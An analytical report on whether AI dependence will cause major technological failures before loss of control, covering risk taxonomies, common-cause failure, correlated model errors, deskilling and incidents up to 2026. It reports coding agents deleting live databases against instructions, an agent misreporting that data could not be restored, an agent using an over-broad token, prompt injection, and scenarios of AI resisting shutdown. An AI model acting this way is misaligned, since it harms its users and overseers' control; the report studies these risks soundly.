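# Will AI cause major technological failures before it causes catastrophe? Accidents from dependence on AI compared with loss of control

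## What is an accident from dependence on AI, and how does it differ from loss of control?

An accident from dependence on AI is unintended harm arising in a service that people can no longer run properly without an AI system. The system fails, or behaves in a way its designers and users did not expect, and the service stops or goes wrong. In a loss of control, by contrast, AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily correct or stop the systems. The extreme form is takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over human institutions.

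On 18 February 2026, the press reported warnings of both accidents from dependence on AI and loss of control. In The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at the University of Oxford, called a Hindenburg moment for AI "very plausible", meaning a public disaster like the 1937 airship fire, caused by companies releasing tools before testing them properly. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported a warning from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that the race between the companies could end in human extinction.

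Debates about which of these comes first often involve three separate claims. The ordering claim is that, if both kinds of event happen, large accidents will come before loss of control. The likelihood claim is that large accidents are more likely than loss of control within ten years. The priority claim is that large accidents deserve more effort than loss of control.

Suppose an official in an energy ministry puts the chance of a major AI accident by 2036 at 70 per cent and the chance of loss of control at 15 per cent. She accepts the likelihood claim but rejects the ordering claim. She thinks utilities will take most of the decade to become dependent on AI, while the next three years are the dangerous ones for control, so if both happen, she expects loss of control first. She still spends her budget on guarding against accidents, because she knows how to keep a manual control room open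 but not how to stop an AI system that evades its overseers. A colleague who gives the same probabilities could spend everything on preventing loss of control, reasoning that a country can recover from a blackout.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Most early discussions of AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued for a third category, structural harm. Misuse occurs when people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm. Examples include deepfakes for political disruption, automated phishing, and drones that work as improvised bombs. Accidents occur when AI systems cause harm by behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something. Structural harm occurs when AI changes the situation that people face and damage follows, even though the technology works as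 designed and nobody abuses it.

Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and on one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped bring on the war. An AI counterpart would be software that tracks missiles and submarines so well that nuclear states fear losing their ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike early in a crisis.

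Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the older categories, accident and misuse, both focus attention on the last step in a causal chain. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The crash was an accident, but its causes were largely structural, so both labels can apply to the same event.

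Some people also object to the word "accident" because it sounds like an excuse. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter took the post to mean that harm from negligence is not an accident. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah's usage, in which "accident" means only that nobody intended the harm, is more practical.

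Misuse can look like an accident to the user of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or a database, and an agent that reads them then acts against its user. This attack counts as misuse because the attacker intended the harm.

### Dependence, and why people cannot simply switch off

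A service depends on an AI system when it cannot run at an acceptable level without that system, because its operators have removed the alternatives or let them decay. An office that drafts every letter with a chatbot uses AI heavily, but it does not depend on AI if its staff could go back to typing the letters tomorrow.

Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, give an invented example of how use becomes dependence. After a run of operator errors, a chemical company installs a machine-learning system that judges when it is safe to open a plant's exhaust vents. It works well and the staff come to trust it. Months later, a windstorm disrupts several sensors, but the system keeps indicating that it is safe, and the operators leave the vents open. Managers elsewhere in the plant start an unscheduled production run, and a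 cloud of chlorine drifts towards downtown. The operators were in the building throughout, but they had lost the habit of checking.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that safety engineers distinguish a loss, such as an accident, from a hazard, a condition that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so. Dependence is a hazard, and that plant was in this condition in the months before the storm. Dependence can grow for years without an accident, so a clean record is weak evidence that a service could cope without its AI system.

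An accident from dependence on AI differs from loss of control most clearly in whether people can turn the system off. When a service depends on a faulty AI system, its operators can usually turn the system off, and the harm comes from having to do without it. When people lose control, they want to turn the system off but can't, because its behaviour prevents them or it keeps running somewhere they cannot reach. A spare control room with trained staff protects against a faulty system but does much less against one that resists shutdown.

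Dependence also matters for loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence published in February, uses the term only for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". If a country's hospitals run on a misbehaving system, shutting it down would severely disrupt care even if it were technically easy, so a fault that engineers could otherwise have contained comes closer to meeting that definition. The survey also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer exercise control. The definition given at the outset covers only the active kind. The passive kind is an extreme form of dependence and can happen without any malfunction.

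### Degrees of loss of control

Under the 2019 division, a system that escapes its operators' control would count as an accident, since it behaves in an unintended way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also classes both reliability failures and loss of control as malfunctions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes accidents, in which nobody realises the consequences, from misalignment, in which an AI system "knowingly" acts against its developers' intent. That test is hard to apply because it depends on what the system knew, but an investigator can usually establish whether people could correct the system once they noticed the problem.

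Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, tried to settle how bad an event must be to count as loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* proposes three degrees. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is maximal and permanent, as in human extinction.

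Stix and colleagues give two real examples of Deviation. A coding agent wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this definition could cover both incidents. Stix and colleagues advise against that reading because the code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, one with a significant impact on the EU market, and because the scenarios that researchers describe concretely are all far larger.

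To find those scenarios, they reviewed 130 works, identified 40 scenarios of loss of control, and judged 12 concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion. After making these estimates, they set the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion in losses at which the US government, in 2011, treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded, four are extinctions, and none falls below the line. They infer that researchers don't use "loss of control" to mean small events. That may be right about usage, but people who write scenarios have little reason to describe minor events.

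A second weakness matters more for the comparison with accidents. The scheme has two axes, severity and persistence, where persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Persistence should separate a rogue system from a broken one, but Stix and colleagues used one cost estimate for both axes. A $30 billion blackout that engineers end by replacing a part would therefore be plotted at the same point as a $30 billion campaign by a system that resists removal.

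In one of their Bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports nearly stop working, and people eventually take the machines offline while the system resists. A patient in one of those hospitals could not tell this loss of control from an accident caused by dependence on AI.

The paper also allows that loss of control may start without misalignment, from what it calls pure malfunction. Its example is a rare string of text that made the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 give bizarre answers. When asked what the string referred to, a model explained the word "distribute". Nobody foresaw this fault, but it is far less serious than a system that people cannot stop. The argument that such faults could cause loss of control depends on what future systems will have access to.

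### Five ways AI can contribute to a failure

Much of the disagreement over particular incidents arises because "caused by AI" can mean several things. AI can contribute to a failure in at least five ways.

An AI component can err, as in Arnold and Toner's hypothetical example of a utility whose software starts and stops power stations according to predicted profit. An engineer at the grid operator accidentally releases simulated data showing a huge oversupply into a public feed. The software responds by shutting down several large plants within seconds, causing a regional blackout.

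An agent with access can take a damaging action, as in the case of the deleted database. It chooses among many possible actions and may take one its operators never considered, whereas the component in the first route has a fixed role and fails by giving a wrong output.

AI-written code or an AI system's configuration change can break a system later, when no AI is running in it. The scope for such failures is already wide. Gongloff (2026), in *Microsoft discovers AI can't keep the email going*, cites the boast of Microsoft's chief executive that AI writes at least 30 per cent of the company's new code.

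An AI service that others rely on can go down. For example, a hospital group that sorts emergency patients with a commercial model could lose access to it when a data centre's cooling fails, even if the model itself works correctly.

Finally, AI can lead people to make the error by speeding up their work. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Senator Mark Warner attributed a run of outages in November 2026 to organisations rushing out several patches at once because AI tools find flaws so quickly.

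Under a strict definition, AI causes a failure only if an AI system's faulty output or action started the failure or allowed it to happen.

| Route | Does the strict reader count it? | Does the harm require dependence? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI component errs | Yes | No, though dependence removes the people who would catch the error |
| An agent takes a damaging action | Yes | No |
| AI-written code or an AI-made change breaks a system | Only if investigators trace the fault to the part that AI produced | No |
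| An AI service goes down | Usually not; the cause is whatever brought the service down | Yes |
| AI speeds up work and people err | No | No |

The strict test excludes the fourth row, which is the purest case of an accident from dependence, so that test alone cannot show whether dependence is dangerous. The broad test includes too much. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. All five routes meet that definition, and as AI spreads through ordinary software, nearly every large outage will too.

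### Where the thresholds lie

In this report, a major technological failure is one that kills at least 100 people, costs at least $1 billion, or stops an essential service across a country. A catastrophe is an event that kills at least a million people or causes a lasting loss of human control over society.

These thresholds are a matter of choice, and they classify some borderline cases oddly. The Hindenburg fire killed 36 people and would not meet the first test. The test for essential services sets no minimum duration, so the halt to flight departures across the United States on 13 November 2026 would meet it, although officials quoted in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) found no sign that AI was the cause. The OECD's definition depends on capacity to cope. According to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related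 terms*, an "AI disaster" disrupts a community or a society and may exceed what it can handle with its own resources, so a small town could suffer one with damage far below a billion dollars.

A major failure will very probably come before a catastrophe, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The threshold for a catastrophe, a million deaths, is ten thousand times the threshold for a major failure, a hundred deaths. Smaller disasters of most kinds are more frequent than larger ones, and a death toll that rises slowly to a million passes a hundred on the way. Only someone who expects AI to take over suddenly or quietly, with no large harm beforehand, has grounds to disagree.

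The comparison is informative when the threshold of harm is the same for both. At a billion dollars in damage, either an accident from dependence or a loss of control at the low end of the Bounded category could come first, because agents with wide access are spreading at the same time as dependence. For an accident to cause a million deaths, an outage would have to be wide and long enough to kill that many people through lack of water or medicine, while every repair failed. That is possible, but it is no longer obvious that such an accident would come before a loss of control that killed as many.

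Accidents from dependence on AI are very unlikely to cause human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that severe disruption is a weaker claim than extinction, and that an argument for extinction must show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail for populations scattered across the planet. A broken power grid doesn't stop people from repairing it, but an AI system working against them might.

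The definition of catastrophe also includes permanent loss of control, which complicates this ranking because it could happen without mass deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path to permanent disempowerment that need not begin with an acute disaster, in which institutions hand over one decision after another until people have no realistic way to take them back. On that path, dependence leads to catastrophe without requiring a major failure first.

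## How could dependence on AI lead to large accidents?

Most services keep working when a single part breaks. A large accident usually happens only when a fault either spreads or disables the main system and its backup together, and people can no longer take over by hand. Sienicki and Sienicki use "propagation" for disruption in one service that contributes to failure in another, and "common-mode failure" for one weakness that makes several services fail under similar conditions. Both can happen in the same event, but several services failing at once does not prove that one caused the others to fail.

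### Normal accidents

The best-known theory of how small faults combine comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, as designed, but then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, because the light showed the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operators concluded that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

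In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that such accidents are nearly unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and operators get indirect or ambiguous information about what is happening. A tightly coupled system has little slack, which *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes as the time, visibility and opportunity that people have to step in before one action causes the next.

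A system that is complex or tightly coupled, but not both, is usually manageable. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) illustrates this with Perrow's examples. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a professor can't teach, the department finds a replacement. A railway is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in a simple sequence, so staff can usually see what caused a delay. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so another failure may occur before its operators work out what is wrong. Reorganising a system often reduces one problem but worsens the other. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), decentralising a system loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and centralising it does the reverse.

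Adding safeguards has a similar drawback. Every alarm, backup pump or automatic shutdown is another part that can fail, and its connection to the equipment it protects creates new interactions. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island was a safety device. Perrow also observed that managers may use a new safety device as a reason to run a plant faster or closer to its limits. Safeguards can still be worth having, but the number of them is a poor measure of how safe a plant is.

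Perrow's theory is of limited use for forecasting AI accidents. He held that the systems he described will have accidents if they run for long enough, but he did not say how long. One accident in 20 years would fit the theory, as would one in 500, so it cannot show that large accidents will come within a decade. The theory also explains fewer disasters than people often assume. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that Perrow himself contrasted the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger with normal accidents. He traced all three to serious management failures, so better management might have prevented them. Bianchi and colleagues nevertheless write that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined.

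### How the theory applies to AI

Bianchi and colleagues argue that AI systems already meet the condition of complexity. Early translation software worked in separate steps, such as labelling parts of speech and then looking up words, and developers could check the output of each. A modern system does the whole job in one neural network, so developers can no longer check each step. Nobody can reliably predict the network's output for an input that was not in its training data.

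They were more cautious about coupling, judging in 2023 that AI was "not tightly coupled" because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected that to change, and gave the example of a self-driving car that takes instructions through a language model connected to its brakes and steering. Their judgment is now out of date because AI agents act on their own output over many steps, often with nobody reading the output between steps. Agents from different firms also interact with each other. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers could cover AI, has a separate category for failures that emerge when one bank's agent interacts with another's.

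Bianchi and colleagues added two properties to Perrow's framework, availability and incompleteness. AI is widely available. Almost anyone can deploy a model, while few organisations can build a reactor, so the possible points of failure are spread across the world. AI is also incomplete, because developers release systems that work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may do worse on unfamiliar data, whereas people expect a power plant to work whenever conditions are normal. Speed adds to both problems, since a model that has a clerk's error rate but works a hundred times faster makes a hundred times as many errors in a day.

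They propose loosening the coupling, for instance with a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation. This would help, but it gives up some of the savings from automation. A company that buys an agent to replace ten clerks will not want to keep paying them to approve the agent's actions.

### Can well-run organisations avoid such accidents?

Some researchers disputed Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid, where organisations run dangerous technology for long periods with few serious accidents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises what these high-reliability organisations have in common:

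- They study every failure and near miss, and they treat a period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- They resist simple explanations, employ people with different kinds of expertise and hold frequent adversarial reviews.
- They always have a small group of people who understand in depth what the system is doing at that moment.
- They practise improvising, so that teams can handle a surprise.
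- They let any member of staff raise an alarm and halt operations.

Organisations can adopt these practices after a disaster. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the automated Aegis defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. The US Navy then brought high-reliability practices to its Aegis cruisers, according to the military analyst Paul Scharre, whom Dietterich cites. But researchers studying high-reliability organisations chose ones that already had good records, so their work is better at describing safe organisations than at showing how an ordinary one could become safe.

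Dietterich concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot reach high reliability. He compared two uses of face recognition. Over 15 deployments at public events, the South Wales Police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms. Control room staff can handle that many false alarms by checking every match. A police officer whose body camera raises a false alarm during an armed confrontation has no time to check it.

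Most organisations that come to depend on AI will probably find these conditions hard to meet. A grid operator might meet them, since it already trains for emergencies. A hospital group that buys triage software from a vendor usually can't inspect the underlying model, and may not hear about near misses at other hospitals. The model may also change after the group comes to depend on it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that when a provider withdraws a widely used model, the risks facing many businesses can change at once.

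Dependence makes some of the conditions harder to meet. Once the software works well, an organization may be tempted to save money by cutting the small group with a deep understanding of operations. The right to halt operations is of little use in a hospital that cannot treat patients without the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a systems safety tradition in which engineers would redesign the service to remove the hazard or add controls that return the service to a normal state. For a hospital, that means keeping a way of working without the software and making sure that the staff can still work that way.

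### When the backup shares the fault

Dietterich also recommended building AI systems from several different models, so that an error in one need not decide the outcome. This redundancy works well only if the models fail at different times. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* describes a 2007 software fault that caused eight F-22 fighter jets to lose their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line. Flying as a group did not protect the pilots from the fault, because every jet had it.

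Engineers call this common-cause failure. They usually measure it with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes it shares with its backup. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) attributes the measure to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

Suppose a utility has two control systems, and each fails with probability p in a given month. A share b of those failures has a shared cause. The chance that the shared cause strikes and takes out both is bp. The chance that one system fails for reasons of its own is (1 − b)p, so the chance that both do so independently is that number squared. The probability of losing both systems is therefore about

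((1 − b)p)² + bp.

With p at 1%, the result depends heavily on b:

| Share of failures with a shared cause (b) | Chance that both systems fail | Compared with full independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 1 times |
| 1% | 0.02% | 2 times |
| 10% | 0.11% | 11 times |
| 30% | 0.30% | 30 times |
| 100% | 1% | 100 times |

At 10 per cent, the shared cause accounts for more than nine in ten of the double failures. Buying a third system of the same kind helps very little. If the shared cause also disables the third, the chance of all the systems failing falls only from about 0.11 to 0.10 per cent, whereas three independent systems would all fail one time in a million. The utility would do better to look for what the systems have in common.

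Well-designed redundant equipment typically has a beta factor between 1 and 10 per cent, and *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives higher values for components that share their design, environment or maintenance. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a scoring method for digital controls in nuclear plants in which the worst score in every category gives a beta factor of 30 per cent.

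A second copy of the same language model helps if a server breaks, but it is almost useless against the model's own mistakes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested two instances of one model and found that both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks where at least one failed. If the two fail equally often, then when one fails, the other also fails about 95 per cent of the time.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

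The obvious safeguard is to use a different model as the backup. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much protection this would give. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

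In the smaller set of models, pairs gave the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the larger set, they agreed on 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Pairs from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size, which makes it harder for a firm to find two accurate models that make different mistakes.

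These figures are not beta factors, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had already failed. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. The agreement matters most when models vote or check each other. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

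A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested voting among 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the best single model 90.5 per cent, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model gave the right answer.

Researchers can test joint failure more directly in programming, by running many versions of a program on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program and found that the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). The agents, which used various models and three programming languages, produced 48 programs that passed an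 initial screening, and the researchers ran each one on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical error. They drew the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues nonetheless consider redundancy worthwhile. Letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting protects well against such an outlier but much less against the shared error, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

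In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection is lost when AI-written programs fail on the same problems, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30 per cent.

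Another measure of shared error is the number of independent models that a group is equivalent to. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models that answer questions about images are equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), when two different models each made a single estimate of an unknown quantity, their errors had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, averaging the estimates of 30 models reduces error only as much as averaging those of 1.65 independent models.

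Some high correlations deserve less weight. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three leading models correlated at 0.77. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Because the models face the same outcomes, their errors would correlate even if their forecasts were unrelated. Two forecasters who always answer "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

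Other researchers report weaker correlations. For *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models attempted 500 everyday calculations, and the correlations between their successes and failures ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, which the researchers took as a reason to combine models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares models from six companies and finds a positive correlation, but its size changes so much with the scoring method that the researchers do not treat any figure as the true effect.

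A different model is therefore a better backup than a second copy of the same model, though much worse than one that fails independently. Choosing a model from a different vendor may add little. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, switching to a different model reduced joint failures in all six comparisons, but pairs of different models did no detectably better when they came from different vendors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests this is because vendors train on overlapping public text and test against the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring how much two models' failures overlap, and measuring again after every update.

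### When everyone relies on the same model

The same reasoning extends from two systems in one organisation to a whole economy if hospitals, banks and utilities all rely on a few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make up 80 per cent of the market, and warns that a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application built on its models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a single point of failure across sectors.

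Researchers call such concentration algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop everywhere, which lets a single disease destroy the whole harvest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. Suppose two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. An algorithm may rank applicants more accurately than either firm's own staff, so each firm gains by adopting it. But if both adopt it, the second firm chooses from the same flawed ranking and no longer corrects the first firm's mistakes. Together, the two firms can end up with worse hires than before.

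Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that critics exaggerate the problem (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). In response to the worry that a shared algorithm will shut some people out of every job, they argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be without one however firms choose. Whoever comes second at one firm may come first at the next. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect. They accept that several algorithms can use more information than one, but suggest that combining them into a single system might recover that advantage, if firms could do so in practice.

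Their reply is persuasive about hiring but does not apply to outages. A rejected applicant leaves a job open for someone else, but when the same fault hits every hospital in a region, no patient gains, and the neighbouring hospital that would normally take the extra patients is affected too.

The type of fault also matters. If a power cut at a data centre makes one provider's model unavailable, a second provider is a good backup even if the two models make similar errors. That protection fails if both providers rent the same infrastructure, and *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) notes that the infrastructure is even more concentrated than the supply of models. It adds that firms can each choose a popular supplier for good reasons and together make the whole sector fragile. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) predicted that Britain would designate major AI providers as critical third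 parties by the end of 2026, under a regime for suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system.

### How fallbacks decay

When every model fails, the last backup is a person. This backup protects a service only if the person's errors are independent of the machine's. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes those errors less independent. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the system has not flagged. A reviewer who approves nearly everything the software proposes fails in nearly all the same cases as the software, so b in the formula above is close to 1.

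People who rely on AI may also lose the skill to do the work without it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, at some clinics with AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and measured how often they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the centres introduced AI (795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent in the three months after (648 examinations). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

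The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. The researchers did not assign examinations at random, and the mix of patients examined without AI may have changed once AI became available. Season or some other trend could also have contributed. The Decoder adds that the study involved a single AI system.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design and found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and in 27.2 per cent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but showed no clear lasting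 gain or loss. Three of these seven doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, so the result for that group is uncertain. The trial also does not rule out a modest decline among the experienced doctors.

On this evidence, rapid loss of skill is possible but unproven. Both studies followed trained doctors who had used AI for only months. Dependence would have its full effect later, when many staff have learned the job with AI from the start. There is little evidence on such people, though one early result is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally, and reported that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

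Cost-cutting alone can leave an organisation without staff who could take over from an AI system. Once the system has worked well for a year or two, managers can save money by closing the manual control room or letting the paper procedures go out of date. Reversing those decisions takes much longer than switching off a model, because the organisation has to recruit and train people again. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) links several failures of Amazon's online store in March 2026 to a period when the company had cut many corporate jobs and made its coding agent mandatory for most engineers. Amazon disputed that its AI tools were at fault.

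A decayed fallback is also easy to overlook. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal work, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre, which they notice only when they need the part. Suppose a water company's AI control system has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and managers assume that the manual fallback fails just as rarely and independently. They would expect to lose both one time in 10,000. If the operators are so out of practice that the fallback now fails half the time, the true figure is one in 200. Managers could discover the difference by running a drill with the AI switched off, but not from the plant's daily operation.

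### Why firms adopt systems that are less reliable

A firm can come to depend too heavily on AI without being reckless. It compares what a system saves with what the firm itself would lose in a failure, but much of the loss from a large accident falls on other people.

Suppose the water company saves $2 million a year by replacing its control staff with an AI system, which adds a 1 per cent annual chance of a serious failure. Such a failure would cost the company $20 million and its customers $500 million. The company's own expected loss is $200,000 a year, so it adopts the system. The combined expected loss to the company and its customers is $5.2 million a year, more than twice the saving.

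Liability is meant to close this gap, since a company that had to compensate its customers in full would keep the staff. But a company cannot pay out more than it has. If it would go bankrupt after losing $100 million, its expected loss is at most $1 million a year, and the AI system still appears to save it money. Customers must also show what caused the failure, which is difficult when the fault is inside a model that nobody can fully explain. And software contracts often cap the supplier's damages, in which case the firm best placed to fix the model bears little of the cost.

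Reputation works better where failures are frequent and customers can leave. A shop whose chatbot gives wrong answers every day will soon get complaints. Rare failures give customers little to judge by, since a system with a 1 per cent annual chance of disaster will most likely run for decades without one. Many customers also can't leave, because no other company can supply their water. Monoculture further weakens the effect of reputation, because if one provider's outage stops every bank at once, no bank loses customers to a rival that stayed open.

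Competition can also make accidents more likely. A firm that spends a year on testing while its rivals cut prices may lose its customers before an accident shows that the testing was needed. In 2018 work summarised in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Matthijs Maas listed competitive races among the reasons to expect normal accidents from AI. Another was that safety is only one of the goals that designers pursue.

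Adopting the software can still be reasonable, because the staff it replaces make mistakes too. Preventing a hundred small errors a year may be worth a slightly higher chance of a large one. But managers see the small errors disappear within months, while the added risk of a large accident may not become apparent during their careers.

Insurance could make that risk visible as a yearly premium, but it works less well for failures that many firms share. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss at one client but cannot easily price the correlated losses from a failure at an AI provider. An insurer that can't price a risk will tend to exclude it or cap the payout, so the water company's managers would learn very little from their premium about the danger of relying on the same model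 as everyone else.

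## What harm have AI systems already done by failing in use?

AI systems have deleted company databases, blocked city streets and contributed to fatal car crashes. But by mid-November 2026, no single failure of an AI system in ordinary use had clearly been a major technological failure, meaning one that kills at least 100 people, costs at least $1 billion or stops an essential service across a country. Conventional software has caused several failures of that size.

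### Coding agents that destroyed data

In the best-known case, from July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using it to build an application. The database held records on about 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that he tried anyway and got it back. Replit's chief executive accepted the blame, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones.

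PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was less lucky. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been working in a test environment, where it ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it on its own. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains what went wrong next:

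- The agent used an access token meant for a narrow purpose, but the token gave it broad powers over the company's account with its hosting provider, Railway.
- Railway's system deleted the storage volume after a single command, without asking for confirmation.
- The backups were on the same volume, and the newest copy elsewhere was months old.

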